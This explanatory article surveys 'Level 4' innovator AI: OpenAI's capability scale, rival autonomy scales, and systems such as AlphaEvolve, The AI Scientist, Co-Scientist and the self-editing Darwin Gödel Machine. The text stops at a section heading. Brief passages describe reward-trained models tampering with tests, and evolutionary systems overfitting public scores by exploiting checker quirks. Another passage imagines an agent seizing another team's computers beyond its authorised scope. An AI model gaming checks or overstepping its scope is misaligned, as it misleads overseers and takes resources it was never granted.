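# "Level 4" innovator AI: systems that generate and pursue their own ideas and goals

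## What "Level 4" means

"Level 4" is the fourth step on a five-step scale that OpenAI drew up in 2024 to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI calls this level "Innovators", meaning AI that can make inventions or help people make them. This broad definition might cover both a program that speeds up a chemist's search for a compound and a system that picks its own research problem, proposes an answer, runs the experiments and decides what to look into next.

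An innovator system is an AI system that produces new ideas and carries them through to a tested result. To do that, it has to repeat a research loop of choosing a question, proposing an idea, testing it, judging the result and choosing the next step. Some people in AI want to build such systems under human supervision. Others would withhold goals and initiative from them, and sceptics doubt that present systems innovate at all. These people can easily misunderstand each other, because "Level 4" barely specifies who does which steps in the loop.

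### Five levels, two wordings

OpenAI presented the levels to its staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg broke the story two days later, under the headline that survives on Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), and the South African news site TechCentral reprinted the report at length. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a short definition of each level, which reached a wider public through Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. Put together, the accounts give this list:

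1. Chatbots: AI that converses in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level. OpenAI's executives had in mind basic problems, and a person with a doctorate but no tools.
3. Agents: systems that take actions, for several days at a stretch, on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

The executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. They considered the list a work in progress and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. Neither account includes a test for deciding whether a system has reached a given level.

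Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the list does not mention AGI. She asked whether AGI arrives at Level 5, at Level 4 when an AI helps with an invention that cures cancer, or at a future Level 6. The answer mattered financially because, under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

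For Level 4 the accounts differ by a few words, and the difference matters. In OpenAI's document the innovator is AI that can "aid in invention". In Bloomberg's own sentence it is AI that can "come up with new innovations". Take AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and whose database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. On the first wording it looks like a Level 4 system, and has been one for years, since a biologist who uses it to design a drug has had help with an invention. On the second wording it probably isn't one. People pose the question, select the training data and set the measure of success, which is why King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, holds that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy. (Ross King is a computer scientist who built one of the first machines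 to do research. It comes up again below.)

The system doesn't set its own goals under either wording. Axios noted at the time that OpenAI's five levels don't refer to AI acting on its own initiative, without human direction. Level 3 comes closest, but its agents work on somebody's behalf. So "AI that pursues its own goals" is an addition to OpenAI's definition. Good innovators may turn out to need goals of their own, but that claim needs an argument that OpenAI's scale doesn't provide.

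### Whose goal is it?

In the textbook definition King uses, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts to maximize its chance of reaching its goals. Today the word usually means a language model with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. Many such models also write out their reasoning as they go, and people or other models can check this text, called the chain of thought, for warning signs.

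The agent's goals come partly from its instructions ("find out why this program crashes") and partly from training by reward, called reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and the training software adjusts the model to make the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely. The system ends up with whatever tendencies earned the score, and these can differ from what the designers wanted. If the score counts passed tests, a model that learns to tamper with the tests scores as well as one that learns to repair the program.

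An assigned goal is one that a person or a training process gives to the system. Suppose a company asks an agent for a cheaper catalyst, and the agent decides to read about nickel compounds and get more computing time. Those are subgoals, which it adopts because they serve the assigned goal. A self-set goal is neither assigned nor adopted to serve an assigned goal. The agent would have one if it began to collect data on an unrelated disease and nothing in its instructions or training explained why.

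The line between the last two blurs when an assignment is vague. If someone tells a system to "do important science," almost any project it picks will count as a subgoal. The vaguer the assignment, the more the system decides for itself, even though it formally never sets a goal of its own. So it helps to ask both whether a system was given an assignment and how much that assignment left open.

Initiative is a separate property. It means taking a step without being asked to take it, and any agent that works unattended for a day has to show some. The people in charge limit it by setting a scope, which is the set of actions and systems they have authorised for the task. An agent can show plenty of initiative within its scope. It can also leave its scope while pursuing an entirely assigned goal, for instance by taking another team's computers to finish the catalyst job on time. So an agent can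 cause trouble without having goals of its own. A system is aligned if it tries to do what people intend and value, and the agent that takes the computers is to some degree misaligned, even if it pursues its assigned goal faithfully.

### From "innovators" to "automated researchers"

In June 2025, Wired reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". OpenAI described the paper as an early attempt. The goals the company has since set dates for have other names.

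In a livestream in late October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's plans to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (quoted in Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information credited the precise forecast, which gave March 2028 for the second goal, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman also wrote that OpenAI's systems might make small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028, which is the closest the company came to putting a date on Level 4 in its original sense.

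A year later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a "research intern" as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met that target. The automated researcher planned for March 2028 is meant to work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision, allowing "iterative improvements". The phrase suggests recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems improve their successors. OpenAI adds that it does not yet know how to pursue full recursive self-improvement safely.

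The automated researcher is a narrower and more definite category than Level 4. It works on AI, whereas the innovator described in 2024 could invent things in any field, and its description now includes supervision. An automated researcher that improves the next model would surely count as an innovator too, but an innovator need not be an automated researcher. For example, a system that discovers antibiotics need not be able to improve itself.

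### Is the top of the scale already superhuman?

Soon after the Bloomberg story, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose topics include AI risk, objected that OpenAI had misnamed its scale. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. A system that innovates presumably finds innovations that people have missed, which could make it superhuman in quality. A system that replaces a whole organization would be superhuman in another of Bostrom's senses, by pooling many smaller intelligences.

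The argument is too broad, because human inventors often produce things that other people have missed and nobody considers them superhuman for it. The post acknowledges this and concedes that OpenAI may have meant systems only as capable as people or human organizations. I would still keep a weaker version of the argument, because software runs fast and is easy to copy. King looks forward to thousands of AI scientists working on a single problem, and a thousand tireless inventors of ordinary talent might together do what no human inventor can.

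The post's other, stronger objection is that the five descriptions need not form a ladder. Many organizations run grocery stores or taxi fleets without employing anyone with a PhD, so an AI might do the work of an organization (Level 5) without PhD-level reasoning (Level 2). It might also learn to innovate (Level 4) before it can work alone for days (Level 3). Abilities have already appeared out of order, since a machine that could not hold a conversation made new scientific discoveries in 2009.

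### Two other scales with a Level 4

Two surveys from August 2026 rank research systems by how much they do without people. Both have a fourth level, but neither defines it the way OpenAI did.

King's scale runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the AI is an ordinary tool, and at Level 1 it does one bounded task, such as analysing a set of data. At Level 2 it combines several tasks, with people selecting and approving along the way. At Level 3 it runs a closed loop in which it picks experiments, carries them out, analyses the results and updates its model, all within a question and a range of experiments that people have set. At Level 4, "research-programme autonomy", it formulates its own subsidiary questions and pursues them across a broad field. People still specify the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. The machine identifies important problems for itself only at Level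 5.

King insists that these levels measure only human intervention. Capability, reliability, risk and the importance of the discoveries need to be reported separately. A Level 3 system may find something important while a Level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work. OpenAI's scale measures capability at Level 2 and independence at Level 3, which may be why its order is so hard to defend.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of autonomy for research done on computers, mostly on AI itself. At L0 the model only assists. At L1 it can search and write code while a person directs the work. At L2 it completes one stage of research alone, and at L3 it chains several stages from idea to report. At L4 the results shape the next step. The paper treats L5, "open-ended", as an aspiration and places no system there.

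They also split L4 into two kinds, according to what closes the loop. In a mechanical loop, a score inside the system triggers the next run. In a validated loop, something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determines whether the hypothesis has to change. A checker is any procedure that tests a result without relying on the model's own judgment. Proof assistants, which verify mathematical proofs line by line, are the strictest kind. Most of the published L4 systems in their audit are mechanical.

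| Scale | What the levels rank | What "Level 4" requires | What people still do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | A mix of skills, independence and size of job | Aiding in invention, or coming up with innovations | Left open |
| King | Human intervention in research | Running a research programme across a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, limits and reviews |
| Ding and colleagues | Autonomy in mostly computational research | Feeding results back into the next step | Often choose the topic or supply a starting template |

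The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, shows how much the scales can differ. Ding and colleagues place it at L4, although people supplied the topic and a code template. King finds that its insights remain largely incremental and close to the code it started from, which is hard to reconcile with a research programme as he defines it. Whether it is an innovator in OpenAI's sense depends on how small an invention can be and still count.

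Readers can disagree about a system's level even when they use the same scale. Ding and colleagues treat the autonomy levels as coarse labels because, when a second reader coded ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two readers agreed on the level only half the time. Readers can therefore learn very little from a claim that a system "is Level 4" unless it also names the scale and describes what the people involved did.

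### Three questions for any discovery

For each result, it is more useful to ask who chose the problem, who had the idea, and who judged the result. These questions follow the research loop and overlap with two of the five axes that Ding and colleagues use to code their systems: initiative (who selects the problem or the next action) and judgment (who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported). A system can automate much of the work between choosing a problem and judging the result while people still do both. OpenAI described its own laboratory in roughly this way in September 2026, saying that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

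Adam, a laboratory robot controlled by a reasoning program, makes a good test case because it is old, simple and well understood. King and his colleagues built it to study baker's yeast and reported its discoveries in 2009. The program stored background biology and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It selected experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, and the robot carried them out. The program then interpreted the data, revised the probability of each hypothesis, and repeated the cycle. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously in this way.

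King's team chose the field, functional genomics, which studies what each gene does. They also chose the problem, which was to find the genes that encode certain enzymes biologists believed were at work in yeast. The team wrote the logic and built the robot. Within those limits, Adam decided which experiment to run next, so it had modest initiative.

Adam came up with its own ideas about which gene might go with which enzyme, and some of those pairings were new to biology. But people had decided beforehand what form an idea could take, so Adam could choose the gene and the enzyme but could not propose any other kind of idea. King writes in his survey that a scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent.

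Adam's findings passed two checks outside the program that proposed them. The first was measurement of the yeast's growth, which a hypothesis about a gene has consequences for. King's team then confirmed the conclusions with experiments done by hand.

Adam's level depends on the scale. It made discoveries, so it satisfies either wording of OpenAI's Level 4, though it made them fifteen years before OpenAI defined the level. It would be a validated L4 under the rule Ding and colleagues apply, because a physical measurement drove its loop. Under King's definitions it fits best at Level 3, because people had fixed both the question and the range of experiments. Adam set none of its own goals, so a system can be a real, if narrow, innovator without any of the independence that makes people nervous about the idea.

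### New to whom, and new in what way

Answering the second question, who had the idea, requires some account of what makes an idea new. The usual starting point is the work of Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, especially *The Creative Mind* (1990). Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A schoolchild who works out a theorem unaided is psychologically creative, even if Euclid proved it first. Historical creativity is a special case of psychological creativity, and it is the kind that matters for patents and for most talk of "innovation".

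Early discovery programs fall on both sides of the line. BACON, from the 1970s and 1980s, recovered the forms of already well-known scientific laws by searching tables of measurements for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. King saw its value in describing part of the discovery process as a series of steps that a machine can perform. Adam's pairings of genes and enzymes, by contrast, were new to history.

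Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching an idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas that nobody had put together. Don Swanson did this systematically in 1986, when he linked published findings about fish oil and blood viscosity with others about Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no paper had connected fish oil to the syndrome. The second is to explore a space of possibilities under fixed rules, as a chess player does and as BACON and Adam did. The third is to transform the space by changing or dropping one of its rules, which allows ideas that nobody could have stated before. A standard example is non-Euclidean geometry, which gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

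None of these kinds of creativity is inherently better than the others, since an exploratory result can be worth a Nobel Prize and a transformed space may contain nothing of interest. But people who ask whether a machine can "really" innovate often have transformation in mind, and the early programs offer few examples of it. Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO, from the same period as BACON, were designed to generate new concepts and rules of thumb as well as new facts. This raised the problem of how a machine can remake its own language and invent concepts its designers never specified, which King regards as still unsolved. He makes a version of it a condition for the higher levels of his scale, where systems would have to change how they represent a problem, invent new kinds of experiment, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment.

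## How a machine generates ideas and chooses what to pursue

Most systems now called AI scientists have two parts. One proposes ideas, and is usually a large language model instructed to vary or extend what came before. The other decides which ideas get more effort. Builders tend to use the same few commercial models for the first part, so their designs differ mostly in the second: what the system keeps, how it scores a candidate, and who wrote the scoring rule. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides research into six stages, from reading the literature to producing a paper, and finds that most systems do well at only two or three.

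### Evolving programs against a score

One family of designs is modeled on natural selection. A language model edits a program, a checker runs and scores the result, and the high-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, made the approach well known. It evolved short functions for building cap sets, collections of points in a special kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set with 512 points; the previous record was 496.

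AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two: FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines at most and used millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from a strong one. The user describes the problem, writes a starting program and marks the parts that the system may change. The starting program can be crude, even a set of functions that return constants. The user also supplies an evaluation function, which takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better. Then the loop runs:

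1. The software picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's background material.
3. A language model writes an edit, in the form of lines to find and lines to put in their place. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a more capable one for occasional better suggestions.
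4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Cheap tests can come first, so that only promising programs go on to expensive ones, which may take around 100 hours of computing.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve's design draws on two older methods for keeping its database of programs varied. If the database kept only the current best program, it would soon fill up with near-copies of it. An algorithm called MAP-Elites sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, so an unusual program survives if it is the best of its kind. Island models let several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suspect that programs that excel on different measures have different structures and so give the language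 model more varied material.

AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during a run. The system stores what it gains from experience in its database, and this reaches the model through the prompt. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with methods such as TTT-Discover, which retrain a model's weights on the problem at hand.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Other methods take fewer than 49, but they can't be applied recursively to multiply large matrices. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimization program that searches for such methods, and evolved the program rather than searching for a method directly. The evaluator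 recorded the fewest multiplications each version of the program reached, and how often it reached that number from different random starts. It also rounded each method's coefficients to whole or half numbers, so that any method that passed was exactly correct. The successful edits included adding random noise to the search and a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers.

Novikov and colleagues then tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Here too, it mostly evolved search programs. Each program started from the best construction so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. The programs that succeeded early on made large gains from a poor start, while later ones were better at refining constructions that were already good.

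A year on, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's own AI chips. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google's cloud customers and later updated their post to say that the system had become generally available in July 2026. According to Google Cloud, customers still have to start by defining a scoring function. Several open-source versions now exist. One of them, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

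A rising score does not show what kind of idea produced it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems on 16 problems and sorted every edit into nine types. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's architecture, made it more efficient or added an outside software library were more likely to raise the score, but the systems tried them less. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. In a typical run, the score jumped and then levelled off, and the winning program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one.

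Some of the gains also disappeared under a second test. Ten of the problems came from programming contests with a public score and a private one. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving the public score but not the private one. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Most of what these systems do is exploration in Boden's terms, and that includes exploring quirks in the checker.

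### Why volume plus a checker works

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that is right in only 1 of every 100 attempts (p = 0.01) has about a 95% chance of being right at least once in 300 attempts (n = 300). With p = 0.001, it needs about 3,000 attempts to reach the same probability, which is still practical if a computer can generate and check each one in seconds.

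But this is only the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and somebody still has to find the successful one. If nothing distinguishes the good attempts from the bad, a person who picks one at random has a 1% chance of picking a good one, however many attempts there are.

When real successes are rare, even a fairly good checker passes mostly failures. Suppose it recognizes every real success but also passes 5% of the failures. Out of 300 attempts, about 3 are real successes and about 15 of the 297 failures also pass, so only about one in six passing results is real. Running 3,000 attempts produces ten times as many of both but doesn't change the proportion. For nine out of ten passing results to be real, the checker could wrongly pass no more than about one failure in 900. A proof assistant can meet that standard, but human experts reading a plausible write-up probably can't.

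The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because attempts by one model share its blind spots. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems at a rate of 2% per attempt and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts per problem will solve only about half of the set. This is a reason to mix models, vary the prompts and keep unusual programs in the pool. Evolutionary systems also deliberately give up independence, since each round builds on the last, and when this goes well, p rises during the run.

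This is why the method has succeeded mostly where a computer can test ideas quickly. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that in mathematics and program search a computer can verify a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as it appears, whereas each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Novikov and colleagues likewise say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, list three conditions behind many recent successes: a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and an automatic objective. Their example is AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's program for improving the training of a small language model. It edits one file, each run lasts at most five minutes, and it optimizes a single number. Academic research fully meets none of these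 conditions, and the importance of a result may become clear only years later.

Having the language model evaluate its own work may not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools. Its developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when evaluating itself.

### Searching a tree of experiments

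The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university partners, has no complete way to check its ideas automatically, because nobody has a formula for whether a machine-learning paper is worth writing. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) gives the fullest account of the system. The language model first builds up an archive of research directions within a subfield that the user names. Each entry has a title, an explanation of why the idea would be interesting and a plan for experiments. The software then searches the literature and drops any idea that looks too similar to existing work.

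The first version of the AI Scientist ran its experiments in sequence, each building directly on the one before. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, found that this often led to short-sighted research, so the second version arranges experiments in a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its script, the plan behind it, the results, the plots and any error message. To make a node, the language model writes a plan and code, and the computer runs the code. If the code crashes, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and problems such as a missing legend also make the node buggy.

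At each step the system chooses several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it uses best-first search, in which a language model compares the working nodes by their measured performance, how training went and the quality of their plots, and the system extends the most promising one. A mistake in one branch does not stop the others.

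The search has four stages, and the best node of each becomes the root of the next. In the first stage, the system gets a basic prototype running. In the second, it tunes the settings until training converges and the code runs on at least two datasets. In the third, it carries out the research plan, and in the fourth, it removes components one at a time to see which ones matter. The third and fourth stages each last until their computing budget runs out. The system also repeats its best experiments with different random seeds to report an average and a spread.

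The system can reliably check whether a program crashes, but it depends on a language model's judgment to choose the best node and to assess the finished paper. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer for that assessment, which combines five model-written reviews into one decision. They tested it on papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. It scored 66% on a measure that averages its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, the same as human reviewers in an experiment at another conference.

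However, the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers wrongly accepted 17%. An error rate of 52% may be tolerable for an opinion on a single paper. But if the Automated Reviewer filtered hundreds of machine-written papers, it would let through about half of the bad ones, which is far worse than the 5% checker in the example above. A stricter threshold would let through fewer bad papers but reject more good ones.

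People therefore did some of the selecting when the team tested the system on real peer reviewers. The team prompted it with a workshop's theme and filtered the outputs at each stage, checking that the idea fitted the theme, the code implemented it correctly and the formatting was right. They submitted three manuscripts, and one scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. Lu and colleagues note that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, but along with others and at a greater total cost. That's true, but picking out the good papers is the hard part when there is no reliable way to check them.

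### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist is for fields such as biomedicine, where the system cannot run the decisive experiment. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). A scientist enters a research goal and any constraints, and several agents divide the work. The agents are copies of a language model with different instructions. One generates hypotheses from the literature, one reviews them for correctness and novelty, one groups similar hypotheses, and one runs a tournament among them.

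In the tournament, a language model compares two hypotheses at a time, for the top contenders by simulating a debate between scientists, and names a winner. The result changes both hypotheses' Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat a new one about 76% of the time, and it gains few points when it does. If the new one wins, the ratings change much more. The method is appealing because judges often find it easier to say which of two proposals is better than to score either one out of ten.

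Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The revised versions are added as new hypotheses that compete with the existing ones, so a bad revision doesn't overwrite a good original. A separate agent collects recurring criticisms from reviews and debates, and the software adds them to the prompts for the next round. As with AlphaEvolve, the ideas can improve during a run without any change to the model.

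A high Elo rating means that a language model tends to choose the hypothesis over others, which doesn't make it true. If the model tends to choose fluent or fashionable proposals, more rounds will select for those qualities. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct, so the ratings carry some information. But the model may have already learned some of those answers, while a new hypothesis about a disease has no settled answer to learn. Such hypotheses have to be tested in a laboratory, where people decide what to test.

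The idea that rival agents generate better plans than a lone one has some independent support. When Abdelmoneum and colleagues built a system for research in machine-learning theory, a single agent tended to settle too quickly on generic or merely elegant plans. Debate between agents improved the plans, and it helped more when each agent had its own aim. One agent pushes for questions that practitioners care about, one for rigorous and new mathematics, and one for a compelling story. They offer this as an engineering lesson rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

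### Choosing an objective without being given one

AlphaEvolve, The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist all start from an objective or topic that a person wrote. An older line of research, mostly on robots and simulated creatures, examines how a machine could choose its own objectives.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search drops the objective altogether. The algorithm describes each candidate by its behaviour, such as where a simulated robot ends up in a maze, and scores it by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far. Candidates that behave unlike the others therefore score higher. In a 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested this in a maze where the direct route towards the exit leads into dead ends. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39.

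The maze suits the method because a robot soon runs out of new places that are easy to reach and has to find harder ones. In a larger space, being different is easy, and a program could write new but worthless sentences forever. People also still decide what counts as a difference when they choose how to describe behaviour.

A curiosity reward encourages a system to seek out situations it doesn't yet understand. The system learns to predict what will happen after each action and earns a reward in proportion to its prediction error. The standard objection is the "noisy TV" problem. A system that comes across a screen of random static can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps earning rewards for watching and may stay there indefinitely.

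Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on curiosity in robots in the 2000s, proposed rewarding learning progress, which is the rate at which the system is getting better at something. Static yields none, because the predictions never improve. A task the system has already mastered yields none either. Here are three tasks, with practice time divided in proportion to recent progress:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
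|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Too hard for now | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |

The second task gets about 94% of the time (0.15/0.16). When its success rate levels off, practice will shift to other tasks without anyone having planned a curriculum. The third task gets no practice, so the system would never detect that something it learned elsewhere had brought the task within reach. The usual remedy is to choose tasks at random part of the time. If 20% of practice is spread evenly over the three tasks and the rest follows the rule, the shares become roughly 12%, 82% and 7%.

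Measuring progress is harder than it looks in the table. With 100 attempts at a task that succeeds 90% of the time, chance alone moves the measured rate by about three percentage points, so the 0.01 in the first row could easily be noise. Some systems also treat a falling success rate as a reason to practice, so that they return to skills they are forgetting. In those systems, noise in either direction can lead to more practice.

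Cédric Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that represent, select and pursue their own goals. In their 2022 survey of the field, they write that such an agent needs ways to describe goals, generate or pick them, and tell whether it has reached one. One way to pick goals is by learning progress. Some more recent systems in mathematics have the same structure. Ding and colleagues mention systems in which a model proposes conjectures and then tries to prove them, while a proof assistant checks the proofs.

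Strictly speaking, an autotelic agent mostly does not set its own goals. No person told the robot to practise the second task, but people built it to maximize learning progress, and practising the second task serves that goal. Its assignment is very vague, something like "get better at whatever you can get better at", and it fills in nearly everything else itself.

### Open-endedness and programs that rewrite themselves

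A learning-progress agent with three tasks will eventually run out of things to learn, but science doesn't seem to. Researchers call a process that keeps producing new things "open-ended". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

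Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error when predicting the system's Tth product after seeing the first t products. The output is novel if later products keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stopped watching after t products (for every T there is some later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)). It is learnable if the error for any given product T falls as t grows, meaning as the observer sees more of the earlier products. A clock's output isn't novel, because anyone who understands the clock can predict it forever, and random static isn't learnable, because past static doesn't help predict future static.

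Because the definition depends on the observer, a system can be open-ended for one person and not for another. It can also stop being open-ended for everyone if its products become so strange that people can no longer learn from them. The definition doesn't require the products to be true or useful, except insofar as the observer chooses to measure errors about things that matter. Since novelty has to continue without end, no finite experiment can prove that a system is open-ended, only that it hasn't stopped producing novelty yet.

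The Darwin Gödel Machine of Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) is a program that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be obtained in practice, so the Darwin version makes a change and then tests it.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines a record of tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own software and writes the code. The system then tests the modified agent on a programming benchmark. If the agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because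 later changes to a mediocre agent may produce a good one.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that generates several solutions and picks one. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive of earlier agents and a version in which the agent making the changes never improved, and both did worse.

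These gains are a limited form of recursive self-improvement. The agent rewrote its tools and working habits, but its language model stayed the same. It also could not alter the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark that defined success, so it could not change its own goal.

### What today's agents do in practice

Language-model agents constantly set themselves subgoals, and some recent designs make the process explicit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, observe that agents which just keep editing code often get stuck on difficult tasks. Theirs first studies the available resources and constraints and draws up a list of the problems that stand in the way of success. It then does research aimed at those problems and keeps notes that people can reuse. Every item on the list is there because of the assigned task. (Subgoals can still cause trouble, since something like extra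 computing time is useful for almost any assignment.)

These agents lack a good way to decide which question deserves the effort. AutoResearch keeps a change only if it improves a single metric, and *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that such a loop, without outside direction, tends to settle into small refinements of its current best version. The metric doesn't show when to abandon a line of work or which odd result deserves a closer look. The paper proposes sending every decision about direction to a program that uses a file describing one researcher's taste, so the system still relies on a person's judgment.

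*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces the problem to the way language-model agents explore. They try different things because the model's output is partly random. The paper defines a curious agent as one that maintains a model of the domain it is investigating, chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve that model, and retains what it learns. This definition is close to Oudeyer and Kaplan's concept of learning progress. The paper treats all three requirements as open problems for language-model agents.

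People usually set the top-level goals, and doing so can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found that experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They kept discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of autonomous research on telecom support tickets, the agents saved time at modest cost, but they also worked best with a person "directing" them and needed some "babysitting" when operations went wrong. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with its own autonomy scale, puts both Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist-v2 at a level where AI does much of the work while people set the agenda and verify the results.

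In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Ko Fujimura (2026) of Otsuma Women's University in Japan gave a coding agent a procedure for finding its own research question. The agent starts from recent technologies, looks for problems in other fields that they might address, discards candidates with known types of flaw and gets a critique from a different model. In all five final runs, it went on to produce a revised paper with no research input from people. But Fujimura still wrote the one or two sentences that set the research area. During 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the questions the agent considered and the papers it chose to write.

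## The case for building automated researchers under human supervision

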